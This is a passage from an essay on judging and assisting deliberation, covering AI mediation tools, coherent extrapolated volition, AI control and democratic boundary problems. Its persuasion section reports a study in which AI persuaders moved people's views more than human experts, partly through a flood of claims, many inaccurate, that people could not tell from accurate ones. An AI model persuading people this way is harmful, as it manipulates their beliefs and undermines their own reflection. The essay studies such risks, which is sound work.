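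A consistent trend in people's opinions may reflect only what the organizers chose to emphasize. If Joe chooses fruit after hearing from the dietitian and cake after hearing from the chef, the director learns only what she already knew, that he cares about both health and pleasure. If he chooses fruit after hearing from both, regardless of who speaks first, she has better evidence of a considered preference.

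### Checking the quality of the result

Neither the size nor the direction of a change in opinion shows that it was an improvement, so a designer needs other evidence and can start by testing what participants learned. A short quiz before and after the discussion should include facts that support each side, because people can learn a lot from a one-sided briefing. If the people who learned most also changed their opinions most, information probably contributed to the change. Pressure or emphasis is a more likely explanation if opinions changed but nobody learned anything.

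Next, the designer needs to know how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened. Stein and colleagues describe a study by Alan Shiell's team in which 92 Australians valued states of health three times over five weeks. The answers had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Suppose 60 of 100 people change their answers on an ordinary retest, and 75 of 100 change them after a discussion. The designer should credit the discussion with about 15 of those changes, not all 75. He can also test people again a few weeks after they deliberate. If deliberation has helped them form a settled preference, their answers should be more stable than before.

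Comparing parallel groups provides another check. A sample the size of the one in Dallas makes about 40 groups of 13, and each goes through the same procedure separately. Their average ratings would differ somewhat even without discussion. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the averages of random groups of 13 will have a standard deviation of about 3/√13, or 0.8. If the averages are spread much more widely than that after the discussions, the result depends on who was in the room or which argument came up first. This is a small, practical version of the worry that different paths of reflection lead to different values.

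Groups that heard the same experts and read the same briefing can also agree because they share a bias. The designer can make agreement more informative by varying the moderators, the order of topics and who writes the briefing. Varying the participants would also help, because a result may depend on who is invited. *MCDA-based deliberation to value health states* reports that participants in a German pilot study had backgrounds in decision-making and public health, which may have made the discussion easier but given ethical questions more weight.

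Finally, the designer can ask participants months later whether they still endorse what they concluded. If a woman has gone back to her old opinion, he can show her the reasons she gave at the time. She might say that she had forgotten them and still finds them convincing, or that she had only gone along with the group. Her answer would help explain why the change faded, which a second rating from 0 to 10 can't do. But brainwashed people can endorse their new views too. The designer should therefore also describe the procedure to participants before it begins, including who wrote the briefing and how the groups will work, and ask whether they would trust a judgment they reached that way.

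## Using AI to assist or predict deliberation

A deliberative poll like the one in Dallas takes days of people's time and a great deal of preparation. No government could hold one for every question it faces, and nobody would hold one for a personal decision like Marta's about Edinburgh. AI could reduce the time and effort in two ways. It can help people deliberate, for example by questioning them or drafting a position that a group might share. It can also replace deliberation by predicting what people would conclude if they deliberated.

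Suppose the cafeteria director gives Joe a chatbot that asks what he wants from his lunches, and after ten minutes he settles on fruit. Because Joe has done the thinking, he can explain his choice, or complain that the chatbot kept bringing up his weight. If the director instead uses a program to predict what Joe would choose after a month of thought, and it predicts fruit, Joe can complain only about the answer. His complaint is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, because he hasn't done the month of thinking it assumes.

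### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafts statements for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It combines two language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text. One drafts statements, and the other, a reward model, predicts how each member of the group would rank them. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

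1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. The system drafts candidate statements for the group, predicts each person's ranking of them, and combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes.
3. Participants rank the statements that the system puts forward, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements in light of the critiques, and participants rank those too.
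6. Participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. Participants never talk to one another, so nobody can dominate by speaking longest, but they also can't ask what someone else meant.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Each group then saw one statement from its mediator and one from the machine, and members preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. That lead is modest given that the mediators were amateurs, and the experiment had no critique stage. The machine's speed may matter more, because it took seconds to do what took the mediators minutes.

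The critiques seem to have helped. In three further cohorts totaling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and withheld them from the machine in some cases. Participants ranked the statements higher when the machine had received their critiques.

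People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group's agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, and in one cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't rise among 372 other people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so reading what others think isn't enough to explain the change. The machine may not be essential, though, because opinions converged about as much in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

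Convergence is a doubtful goal for a designer who wants to know what people would think on reflection, since a group can converge on whatever is easiest to agree to. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's criticism that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas had in mind. Tessler and colleagues also asked whether agreement is desirable, and noted that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair. They also checked whether the machine's statements underrepresented minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of the average divided group, and an analysis of the wording found that their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, the majority side grew more often than the minority side.

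The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Agreement between parallel groups is useful evidence, but the groups all had the same mediator, which might have pushed them the same way. The researchers tested for this and found no significant link between the side the machine's statements leaned toward and the direction in which people's opinions moved. A shared mistake could also have moved everyone in the same direction, because the assembly had no briefing or experts and the machine can't check facts.

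Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a single statement for a thousand participants might be too bland to mean anything, and that nobody could easily tell whether the AI had invented some of the opinions in it. They suggest dividing people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with clusters of tables, so that anyone can inspect the statements at each level. They also worry that the reward model may predict badly for people who write in non-standard English, and propose showing participants the predictions about them so that they can correct errors.

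### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans which values are wiser, rather than asking them to agree on an answer. The participants were representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The others come from a parent whose son won't do his homework and from someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot.

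A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what an AI should consider when answering. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan protected, or when the person had lived by it and what they had paid attention to at the time. It condensed the answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person thinks is worth attending to for its own sake in that situation. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but would put on the card only whether the two could talk intimately there. Participants could edit the card until it satisfied them, and 97 percent ended up with one.

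Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. Where a majority saw a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

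Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the best values for a situation. Each arrow points from one value to another that people judged wiser, and it counts for more if other arrows point to the value it comes from. If some people judge honesty wiser than politeness, and others judge tactful honesty wiser than honesty, tactful honesty gains from both judgments, although nobody compared it with politeness. The researchers liken this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of holding a vote on the candidates.

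The method was meant to bring out relevant experience without anyone having to appoint experts. One card on the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, the card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result fits Mill's view that people with experience should judge between pleasures, but it concerns only one card on one question.

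About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, a similar share thought the final graph was fair, and 70.3 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. The method's weak point is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to bias in the model. A skilled writer could make a move in either direction between caution and boldness look like growth. A designer could test for this by writing stories in both directions and showing them to different people. If majorities approved of both, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's skill as a writer. The arrows formed only one small circle, which suggests that the judgments were fairly consistent, but a consistent bias in the stories would have the same effect.

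Several of the same researchers have since proposed a broader program. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a preference ranking doesn't record why someone holds it, so one that comes from ambition looks the same as one that comes from social pressure. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which would preserve those reasons and help distinguish values from addictions and passing fads. They list the values cards as an early example, and describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

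### Reflecting with one person

The Habermas Machine and the moral graph both combine the views of many people. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method that works with one person at a time. A language model leads the person through a conversation about how she wants an AI to behave, which is meant to help her form her values as well as state them. The system then uses what she said to build a personal reward model, which can score new behavior by her standards.

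With the video service, for example, the viewer might first ask for documentaries. When the system shows her a sample list, she notices that three of the films are about famine and adds that she doesn't want to go to bed upset. Her personal reward model would then give a list like that one a lower score, even though it meets her first request.

*Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis that presents the method, reports that its reward models were more accurate and needed fewer examples than those from methods without reflection, especially when people's values differed. The 2024 paper didn't use the reward models to train an AI, and it notes that their imperfections could carry over to any AI that learned from them.

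If predictions are more accurate after the conversation, it may have helped people discover what they cared about, or it may have talked everyone into a simple rule, which would also make them easier to predict.

### When help becomes persuasion

Language models are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared them with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the main task, a person rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared this change in rating with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

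| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

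The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

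Asking people whether they learned something therefore can't show that an AI helped them reflect. The 70.3 percent who said they had after building the moral graph may be right, but people who had just heard a string of falsehoods might say the same. Liking the conversation is no better a test, since people found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

How much people change their minds doesn't settle the matter either. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on policy, which is good evidence that the assistant wasn't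 persuading anyone. But help with reflection sometimes ought to change people's minds. For example, telling Marta the truth about her course credits would have been little use to her if it hadn't changed her plans.

A more informative test is to reverse the AI's instructions. Suppose people's support for a proposal starts at 50. An AI told to support the proposal moves one group to 63, and an AI told to oppose it moves another group to 37. The 26-point difference reflects only the instructions. Now suppose two teams with opposite politics each build an assistant to help people think the question through, and both groups end up near 58. That result depends much less on who built the assistant. This is a measurable version of the test Carlsmith considered for his orator, who could have persuaded him of anything. The test can miss a bias that both teams share, and participants are poor judges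 of accuracy, so the designer also needs independent fact-checkers.

Slowing the AI down might help too, since Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. Asking people again later is also worthwhile. Among participants who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. As in Dallas, people may have forgotten good reasons or recovered from bad ones. Either way, a system that learned people's values from their answers right after the conversation would have learned from a shift that mostly didn't last.

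By these standards, the Habermas Machine looks better than the persuaders, because nobody gives it a side to argue for. But it is designed to produce statements that people will endorse, and people may endorse a statement because it sounds well informed. The machine's statements were longer than the mediators', at about 126 words against 105. People still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length, so length alone doesn't explain the higher agreement.

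### Coherent extrapolated volition

The Habermas Machine also predicts how each person would rank its drafts. Participants correct those predictions within minutes by ranking the statements themselves. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about delegating deliberation to AI representatives, explains that someone might want to drop that step because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can deliberate. A representative has to predict what its owner would say, and it relies more on prediction the less often she checks on it.

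Some AI theorists hope to build a powerful AI that acts on people's "actual preferences", though nobody has a satisfactory definition of that phrase. One route is to solve metaethics, the study of what value judgments are and what could make them true, and then apply the solution. Another is to work out how people make progress in philosophy, and use that understanding to solve metaethics. The third is to have people deliberate for a very long time under good conditions, or to approximate what they would conclude. That route may lead back to the others, because the people deliberating might decide that they need to solve metaethics first.

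Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on approximation. crazy88 and a co-author quote his definition, in which each clause has a separate function.

| Clause | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| "if we knew more" | Correct people's factual mistakes, such as Marta's belief about her credits |
| "thought faster" | Include conclusions they would reach only with much more thinking |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Give weight to their ideals, such as a tactless woman's wish to be kinder |
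| "had grown up farther together" | Include what they would learn from living and talking with one another for longer |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Act only where the different ways their views might develop lead to similar results |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's wishes support one another, and hold back where they conflict |
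| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Let people's own standards decide which changes to make |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Read the result in the sense people intend, unlike a genie who grants the literal wish |

The clauses on convergence and coherence make CEV more cautious than a plan to maximize whatever idealized people want. Yudkowsky compared it to emergency first aid for civilization, which would leave people to decide their own future afterward. CEV also extrapolates "as we wish," which respects someone like Marta, who may not want anyone to reason away her fear. This raises Carlsmith's question again, because her wishes about the procedure may depend on whether the AI consults her before or after improving her.

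The comment apparently by Yudkowsky describes how an AI might begin. It watches a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. If she is reaching for a glass of bleach, an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. The AI then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The revised model predicts that she would ask for water. According to the comment, an accurate model of a human being would be very messy, and it is hard to extract coherent wishes from it. The bleach is an easy case because her mistake is plainly about a fact. With Marta's fear of separation, it isn't clear which part is a belief and which is a value.

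### Indirect normativity

CEV is an example of what Bostrom called indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. The comment gives the main reason for this, which is that human values are numerous and programmers can't foresee everything they would regret leaving out. The ancient Greeks in the Arbital entry would also have needed a procedure instead of a list.

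Christiano proposed a formal version in 2012. He defined an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would specify after deliberating at length in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer to help. The simulation would be far too large to run, but the AI doesn't need to run it. It treats the outcome as an unknown mathematical fact and acts on its best estimate, much as a chess program estimates who would win from a position it can't analyze fully. This gives the AI a definition precise enough to approximate, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from the philosophy student. But the AI's goal then depends on the person in the simulation. If years alone with a computer would drive her mad, the goal is whatever she would write down in that state. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI.

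### What a prediction could be checked against

Designers can test predictions about short deliberations. Before the next deliberative poll, they could have a program predict each participant's final answers, seal the predictions, and compare them with the real answers afterward. They could also predict what one person, Marta, will say after a week of thinking, then compare that with what she does say. She shouldn't see the prediction first, because it might influence her. The test for models of a person's judgment in Cailloux and Meinard's framework adds another check, since Marta can say whether the reasons a program attributes to her would convince her.

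Even these tests are easy to misread. After 60.3 percent of rounds with the Habermas Machine, participants said their views hadn't changed. Going by these reports, a program that always predicted "no change" would be right about 60 percent of the time without representing deliberation at all. A useful predictor has to beat that rule, and do so among the people who changed their minds. Its accuracy also has an upper limit, because people who answer differently on a retest for no reason can't be predicted perfectly.

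A program that accurately predicts how people's opinions change over a weekend may still fail to predict what they would think after ten years of reflection, partly because small errors can add up. Suppose a program predicts how 526 people's opinions will change over a week on a scale from 0 to 10, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average error then has a standard error of 2/√526, or about 0.09 points, so a bias of 0.05 points a week would probably go undetected. If that bias continued at the same rate for 100 weeks, it would add up to 5 points, half the scale. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real deliberation may correct some errors along the way.

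In a weekend, Marta can learn about her credits and hear a few arguments, but over ten years she would also make new friends, perhaps have children, and come to trust different people. Two programs might predict her views after the weekend equally well, while one predicts that those views will then settle and the other that they will keep drifting. The weekend's results would give the designer no reason to choose between them.

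The Dallas results show how a good short-term prediction can mislead. On immigration, most of the change in participants' views had disappeared ten months later. A program that perfectly predicted their average view at the end of the weekend would have been wrong by 0.84 points if used to predict the later average. Predicting no change from their original views would have been wrong by only 0.33. The comparison is imperfect because participants went home after the weekend instead of deliberating for ten months. But hardly anyone has deliberated for even that long under good conditions, so there are few better results to test against.

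Designers can extend the tests gradually, from a day to a week to a year, and see how quickly accuracy falls. These tests would be useful because a program that failed after a month couldn't be trusted to predict a decade. But designers will have no actual result to compare with a prediction of the thousand years of thought that Carlsmith imagined. They would have to trust the program because of how it works, which would require understanding why human deliberation improves judgments when it does.

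### Leaving people in control

Christiano has argued, in an online exchange about deliberation, that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to help people stay in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. It doesn't need to share the preferences they would have on reflection. Marta's assistant could find out the truth about her credits, ask the university to hold her place, and otherwise leave her to think, without having to know whether she would end up a midwife. This approach avoids much of the problem of checking predictions, because people can test competence on tasks whose results they can see.

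Christiano's critic in the exchange replied that an AI that can't work out what people would want on reflection is incompetent in at least one way, and may well be in others. The point has some force even for a modest assistant, because it can't keep every option open. Marta, for example, may have to give up her flat in Bristol to get one in Edinburgh. To decide which options are worth protecting, the assistant needs a rough idea of what she might come to want. Christiano can accept this, because a rough idea is much easier to get than her final preferences, and she can correct it.

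They also disagreed about how much proof people need before they let a machine influence their thinking. Christiano said he would trust his future self to reason well after using a toaster or a textbook on relativity, even without deeply understanding its design. The critic answered that people have long experience with toasters and with textbooks by human authors, and that these rarely send anyone's thinking permanently off course. People have no such experience with an AI that builds long deliberations out of many short imitations of human thought. Those imitations might leave out slow changes in a person that affect the outcome of her deliberation. A textbook could also contain subtle errors that did no harm until another powerful AI exploited them.

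Reflection can go wrong even without AI interference. A person thinking alone for years may get stuck or become obsessed, and groups have talked themselves into terrible ideas. Humanity seems to have made moral progress over centuries, but nobody knows exactly what made it possible or how to preserve it. An AI that protected people's control over their own reflection would leave room for these failures too. Christiano's position is still attractive because people who remain in control can notice and correct some of their mistakes. They might not be able to do so after a powerful AI has acted on a wrong prediction.

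Christiano's condition depends on what "in control" means, though. The people who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI could type whatever they liked and were free to disagree, yet 48 percent of those who initially opposed the proposal supported it by the end. If that freedom counts as being in control, an AI could meet the condition and still largely determine what people conclude. A stricter condition would require that people's conclusions not depend on which side the AI favors, which designers could check by reversing its instructions.

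## Deciding whose deliberation counts and with what weight

An AI that passed this test would leave people to reach their own conclusions, but somebody would still have to decide which people it helped and what to do when they disagreed. Suppose a village of 1,000 adults is considering a waste incinerator that would cut its heating bills but send smoke over a smaller village next door. Even if everyone in both villages thought carefully about the plan for a month, the council would still have to answer three questions. The first is standing, or whose good matters, and the answer may include the neighbors' babies and the sheep in the fields between the villages. The second is participation, or who deliberates. Babies and sheep can't deliberate, even if their good matters. The third is weight, or how the council should combine the conclusions of people who disagree.

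Standing, which means having your welfare count, is easy to confuse with participation, which means having a say in decisions. A violent man's toothache can matter as much as anyone else's, even if the council won't let him help decide how to treat other people.

### Choices that come before any vote

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals, such as Yudkowsky's CEV, for an AI that acts on society's combined ethical views. The designer of such an AI has to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum calls the first decision "standing", but because it concerns people's views, it also covers participation.

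He argues that the designer can't leave these decisions to the AI or to a vote. A group can debate its own membership, but how it does so depends on who already belongs. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

A designer can also make these decisions without noticing. Baum imagines a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster gets them home sooner but exposes everyone else to more pollution. He cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed. The engineers have given standing only to the people inside the car, though they may think they have just respected people's preferences.

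Baum concludes that designers who consult society still have to make ethical choices, which weakens the case for consulting it. He is right that they can't avoid these choices, but he also points out that a designer who programs in a fixed ethical view faces similar ones, such as whether future generations count. A designer who consults people can at least publish her choices about whom to include and let others challenge them.

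### The boundary problem

In political theory, the boundary problem is the difficulty of deciding who belongs to a democratic group. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains how it leads to a regress. A democracy needs a rule about who can vote before it can hold a vote. If another democratic body chooses the rule, somebody has to decide who belongs to that body, and so on.

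Suppose the villagers vote 600 to 400 for the incinerator. Its smoke would affect 500 adults next door, 450 of whom oppose the plan.

| Who votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers only | 600 | 400 | Build |
| Villagers and neighbors | 650 | 850 | Don't build |

The council might hold a vote on whether to include the neighbors. If people vote according to what they want for the incinerator, the villagers alone will exclude the neighbors by 600 to 400, but the villagers and neighbors together will include them by 850 to 650. Each electorate confirms its own membership, so neither result can show which electorate is right. Counting each neighbor as half a vote, as a compromise, produces a tie at 625 each.

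Real cases have the same structure. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, describes a local referendum on charging drivers to enter central Stockholm. Only city residents could vote, but many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

Some theorists, including Robert Dahl, concluded that democratic theory can't solve the problem. Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. We have to choose a group before we can use the method, and the ideal can help us judge which choice would be fair. On this view, the regress ends with an argument about fairness that the villagers may still reject.

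### Being affected by a decision and being subject to it

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision a say in making it. It explains why a country seems to wrong its neighbors if it builds a nuclear power station on the border without consulting them. But it is hard to say who is affected before anyone has decided, because the outcome can depend on who votes. Suppose a village would vote to build an incinerator whose smoke would reach its neighbors, but the neighbors would block the plan if they could vote too. The decision then changes the neighbors' air only if they are left out of the vote.

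Robert Goodin therefore argued in 2007 that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could include almost everyone in the world. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower version, which covers only those actually affected, against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent. A council could avoid some of the difficulty by comparing the options before it. One option puts smoke over the neighbors' houses and the other doesn't, so the choice affects them whichever option the council picks.

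In his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin also explains why so many people feel that only those who live in a place should vote there. People who live close together usually deal with one another more often, more deeply and on a wider range of matters, so living nearby used to be a good guide to whose actions would affect whom. Because trade, war and government policy now affect people much further away, Goodin concludes that the right to vote should sometimes extend across borders.

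Miller objects that being affected by a decision doesn't generally give someone a right to help make it. A job applicant may have more at stake than anyone on the selection committee, but nobody thinks she should join it. The committee owes her a fair hearing. Similarly, the village could owe the neighbors serious consideration of their health without owing them votes.

Miller thinks the all-subjected principle is usually the better guide to who should vote. It gives a say to everyone a body can bind with its rules, which are usually backed by force. Such rules shape people's lives, and a vote gives them some protection against domination. The Stockholm commuters have a good claim under this principle, since they would have to pay the charge. The neighbors' claim is weaker, because nobody would be ordering them to do anything.

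Goodin replies that this principle also extends well beyond borders, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism anywhere in the world. Miller answers that a law against something a person would never do hardly shapes her life. That seems right for counterfeiting, but it doesn't help with the smoke, which could shape the neighbors' lives more than most laws do. Miller admits the principle can be too narrow. If a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, the people who live there should be able to join in, even though the association can't force them to do anything.

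He also thinks theorists focus too much on who votes and too little on which questions a group may decide. Oxford City Council can organize rubbish collection but not health services. Perhaps a county council should decide about the incinerator, because its area includes both villages. *Defining the demos* (2012) similarly shifts attention from who decides to the limits on what a group may do. A national limit on smoke could protect the neighbors without giving them a vote.

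Such a limit may protect the neighbors better than votes would. If there were only 100 neighbors and 90 opposed the plan, including them would change the result from 600–400 to 610–490, and the village would still build the incinerator. As Miller points out, including a minority in a vote needn't change the outcome in its favor. A national government has to set the limit, which again raises the question of who should decide, but the village would no longer be the only judge of how much smoke its neighbors should breathe.

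### Children, future people and animals

Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Excluding them from voting may do little harm if their parents speak for them, but nobody has such a close tie to people who will be born in 200 years. Psychologists generally find that people value future events less than present ones. Baum also quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who treated it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members.

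If a system counts future people and animals only as far as present voters care about them, those voters effectively decide their standing. Manski (2025) notes in *What is the general Welfare?* that people may disagree about whether social welfare includes past generations, future ones or other forms of life. Baum gives the example of robots that look after livestock and learn their values only from people. Such robots could continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by carrying out the managers' wishes without the sympathy a farmhand might feel.

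A hedonist can count a hen's pain directly, because it matters whether or not the hen has any views. A theorist who defines welfare by informed preferences has more trouble, since it is unclear what an informed hen would want. Carlsmith's example of a dog with a godlike mind raises the same difficulty. In practice, both theorists might rely on how hens behave and what seems to distress them.

One way to give such beings a voice is to appoint a proxy, a person who speaks for someone who can't take part. A citizens' panel on the incinerator could reserve a seat for a woman who represents future residents. She might ask where the ash will go in 50 years when everyone else is discussing heating bills. But future residents can't correct her if she misunderstands them, or replace her if she promotes her own opinions.

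It is also unclear how many votes the proxy for future residents should have. With a single vote she would be easy to ignore, but with one for every future resident, the living might never win another vote. Baum raises a similar problem about AI systems with standing, which could outnumber humans because they are easy to copy. The panel can avoid this problem by counting everyone's welfare when it assesses the plan and giving the proxy a right to raise objections and get answers, instead of a large block of votes.

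In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that the all-affected principle requires us to include distant generations, because he thinks our decisions can't affect them. A well-known argument for a view like this starts from Derek Parfit's observation that policies change who meets whom and when they have children. If the village builds the incinerator, different people will eventually be born there. They couldn't complain that the plan had made them worse off, since without it they wouldn't have existed. Even if this shows that future people have no claim to a vote, a council that cares how well people live, whoever they turn out to be, still has a reason to keep the water clean.

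### Lot, volunteers and experts

Baum distinguishes two reasons for consulting many people: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and a crowd may reach better answers than a few designers. The second reason requires a standard for better answers that doesn't come from the crowd. The council has more reason to favor knowledgeable participants if it mainly wants good answers than if it mainly wants to give people a say.

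Choosing participants by lot gives everyone on a list the same chance of an invitation, but a small panel can miss whole groups. If 2 percent of the population has severe asthma, a random panel of 100 has about a 13 percent chance of including nobody with it. Refusals can also skew the panel. If 30 percent of residents distrust the council and accept invitations half as often as everyone else, they will make up only about 18 percent of the panel. Organizers can correct for age or income, since they usually know both, but they may have no record of who distrusts the council.

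An open meeting is cheaper than a random panel, and the people who care most about the plan will probably come. Some of them will know things the panel wouldn't, such as what smoke does to a child with asthma. But people with young children or evening jobs may stay at home, and an organized campaign can fill the hall. The number of people on each side at the meeting is therefore weak evidence of what everyone thinks.

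Experts know more about the consequences. A toxicologist can estimate how many people the smoke from cheaper heating will make ill, but that doesn't qualify her to decide how much illness the savings are worth. Moral philosophers have thought more about such trade-offs, but Baum doubts that careful thought always improves people's ethical views. He mentions David Benatar, whose reasoning about the harm of being born led him to conclude that people shouldn't have children.

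A council can combine these methods by having experts present the facts, inviting anyone who would live with the smoke to describe their concerns, and then asking a panel chosen by lot to reach a judgment. The panel would still have to convince everyone who wasn't on it.

### Why a citizen should accept the panel's judgment

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who meet to deliberate on a public question. Some reformers want to give mini-publics a formal role in political decisions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that this would make the political system less legitimate, because other citizens would be expected to defer blindly to the participants.

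Her objection is strongest when deliberation works. A random sample starts out with roughly the same opinions as the public, but if its members change their minds, they no longer hold the opinions that made them representative. At the deliberative poll in Dallas, for example, many Republicans stopped supporting admitting fewer refugees. It is hard to see why Republicans at home, who haven't heard the discussions and still want fewer refugees, should accept the conclusion just because people who used to agree with them have changed their minds.

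Defenders of mini-publics see this difference between the participants and the public as the point of the exercise, since most citizens don't have time to study refugee policy. Some add that the deference needn't be completely blind, because the woman at home can find out how the organizers chose the participants, who wrote the briefing and what reasons the participants gave. Citizens already rely on juries and members of parliament without following every argument.

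The comparison with members of parliament is imperfect because voters can remove members at the next election. In *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, Ballangé (2024) considers trusting participants because they are fellow citizens, because of the quality of deliberative experiments in general, or for practical reasons. He argues that all three involve blind trust and so fall short of the justification citizens owe one another, even if they make people more willing to accept the results.

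In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defends her position against critics but supports using mini-publics in ways that would strengthen democratic decision-making. For example, a mini-public could publish the arguments that changed its members' minds and let other people judge them. That would answer much of her objection, though it is slower and might persuade fewer people.

The objection has less force against using a mini-public as evidence of people's welfare. A health agency can learn from a panel's considered views about pain without telling anyone to adopt them. The objection is stronger if the agency sets its budget by those views, since people who disagree have to live with the result. An AI company that trains a system on a panel's conclusions faces a similar objection.

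### Whose way of speaking counts

People included on a panel may still not have an equal chance of being heard. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that calls for calm, reasonable discussion tend to favor people who already have high status. Others are more likely to recognize their way of speaking as reasonable and to listen to them. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), the philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly argued that the usual norms of deliberation treat an assertive, formal and unemotional way of speaking as neutral, although it reflects particular cultures and kinds of education.

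Suppose a retired lawyer tells the incinerator panel that the evidence of harm is inconclusive, and a cleaner then gets angry as she describes her son's asthma attacks. The others may remember the lawyer as sensible and the cleaner as upset, even though she told them more about what was at stake.

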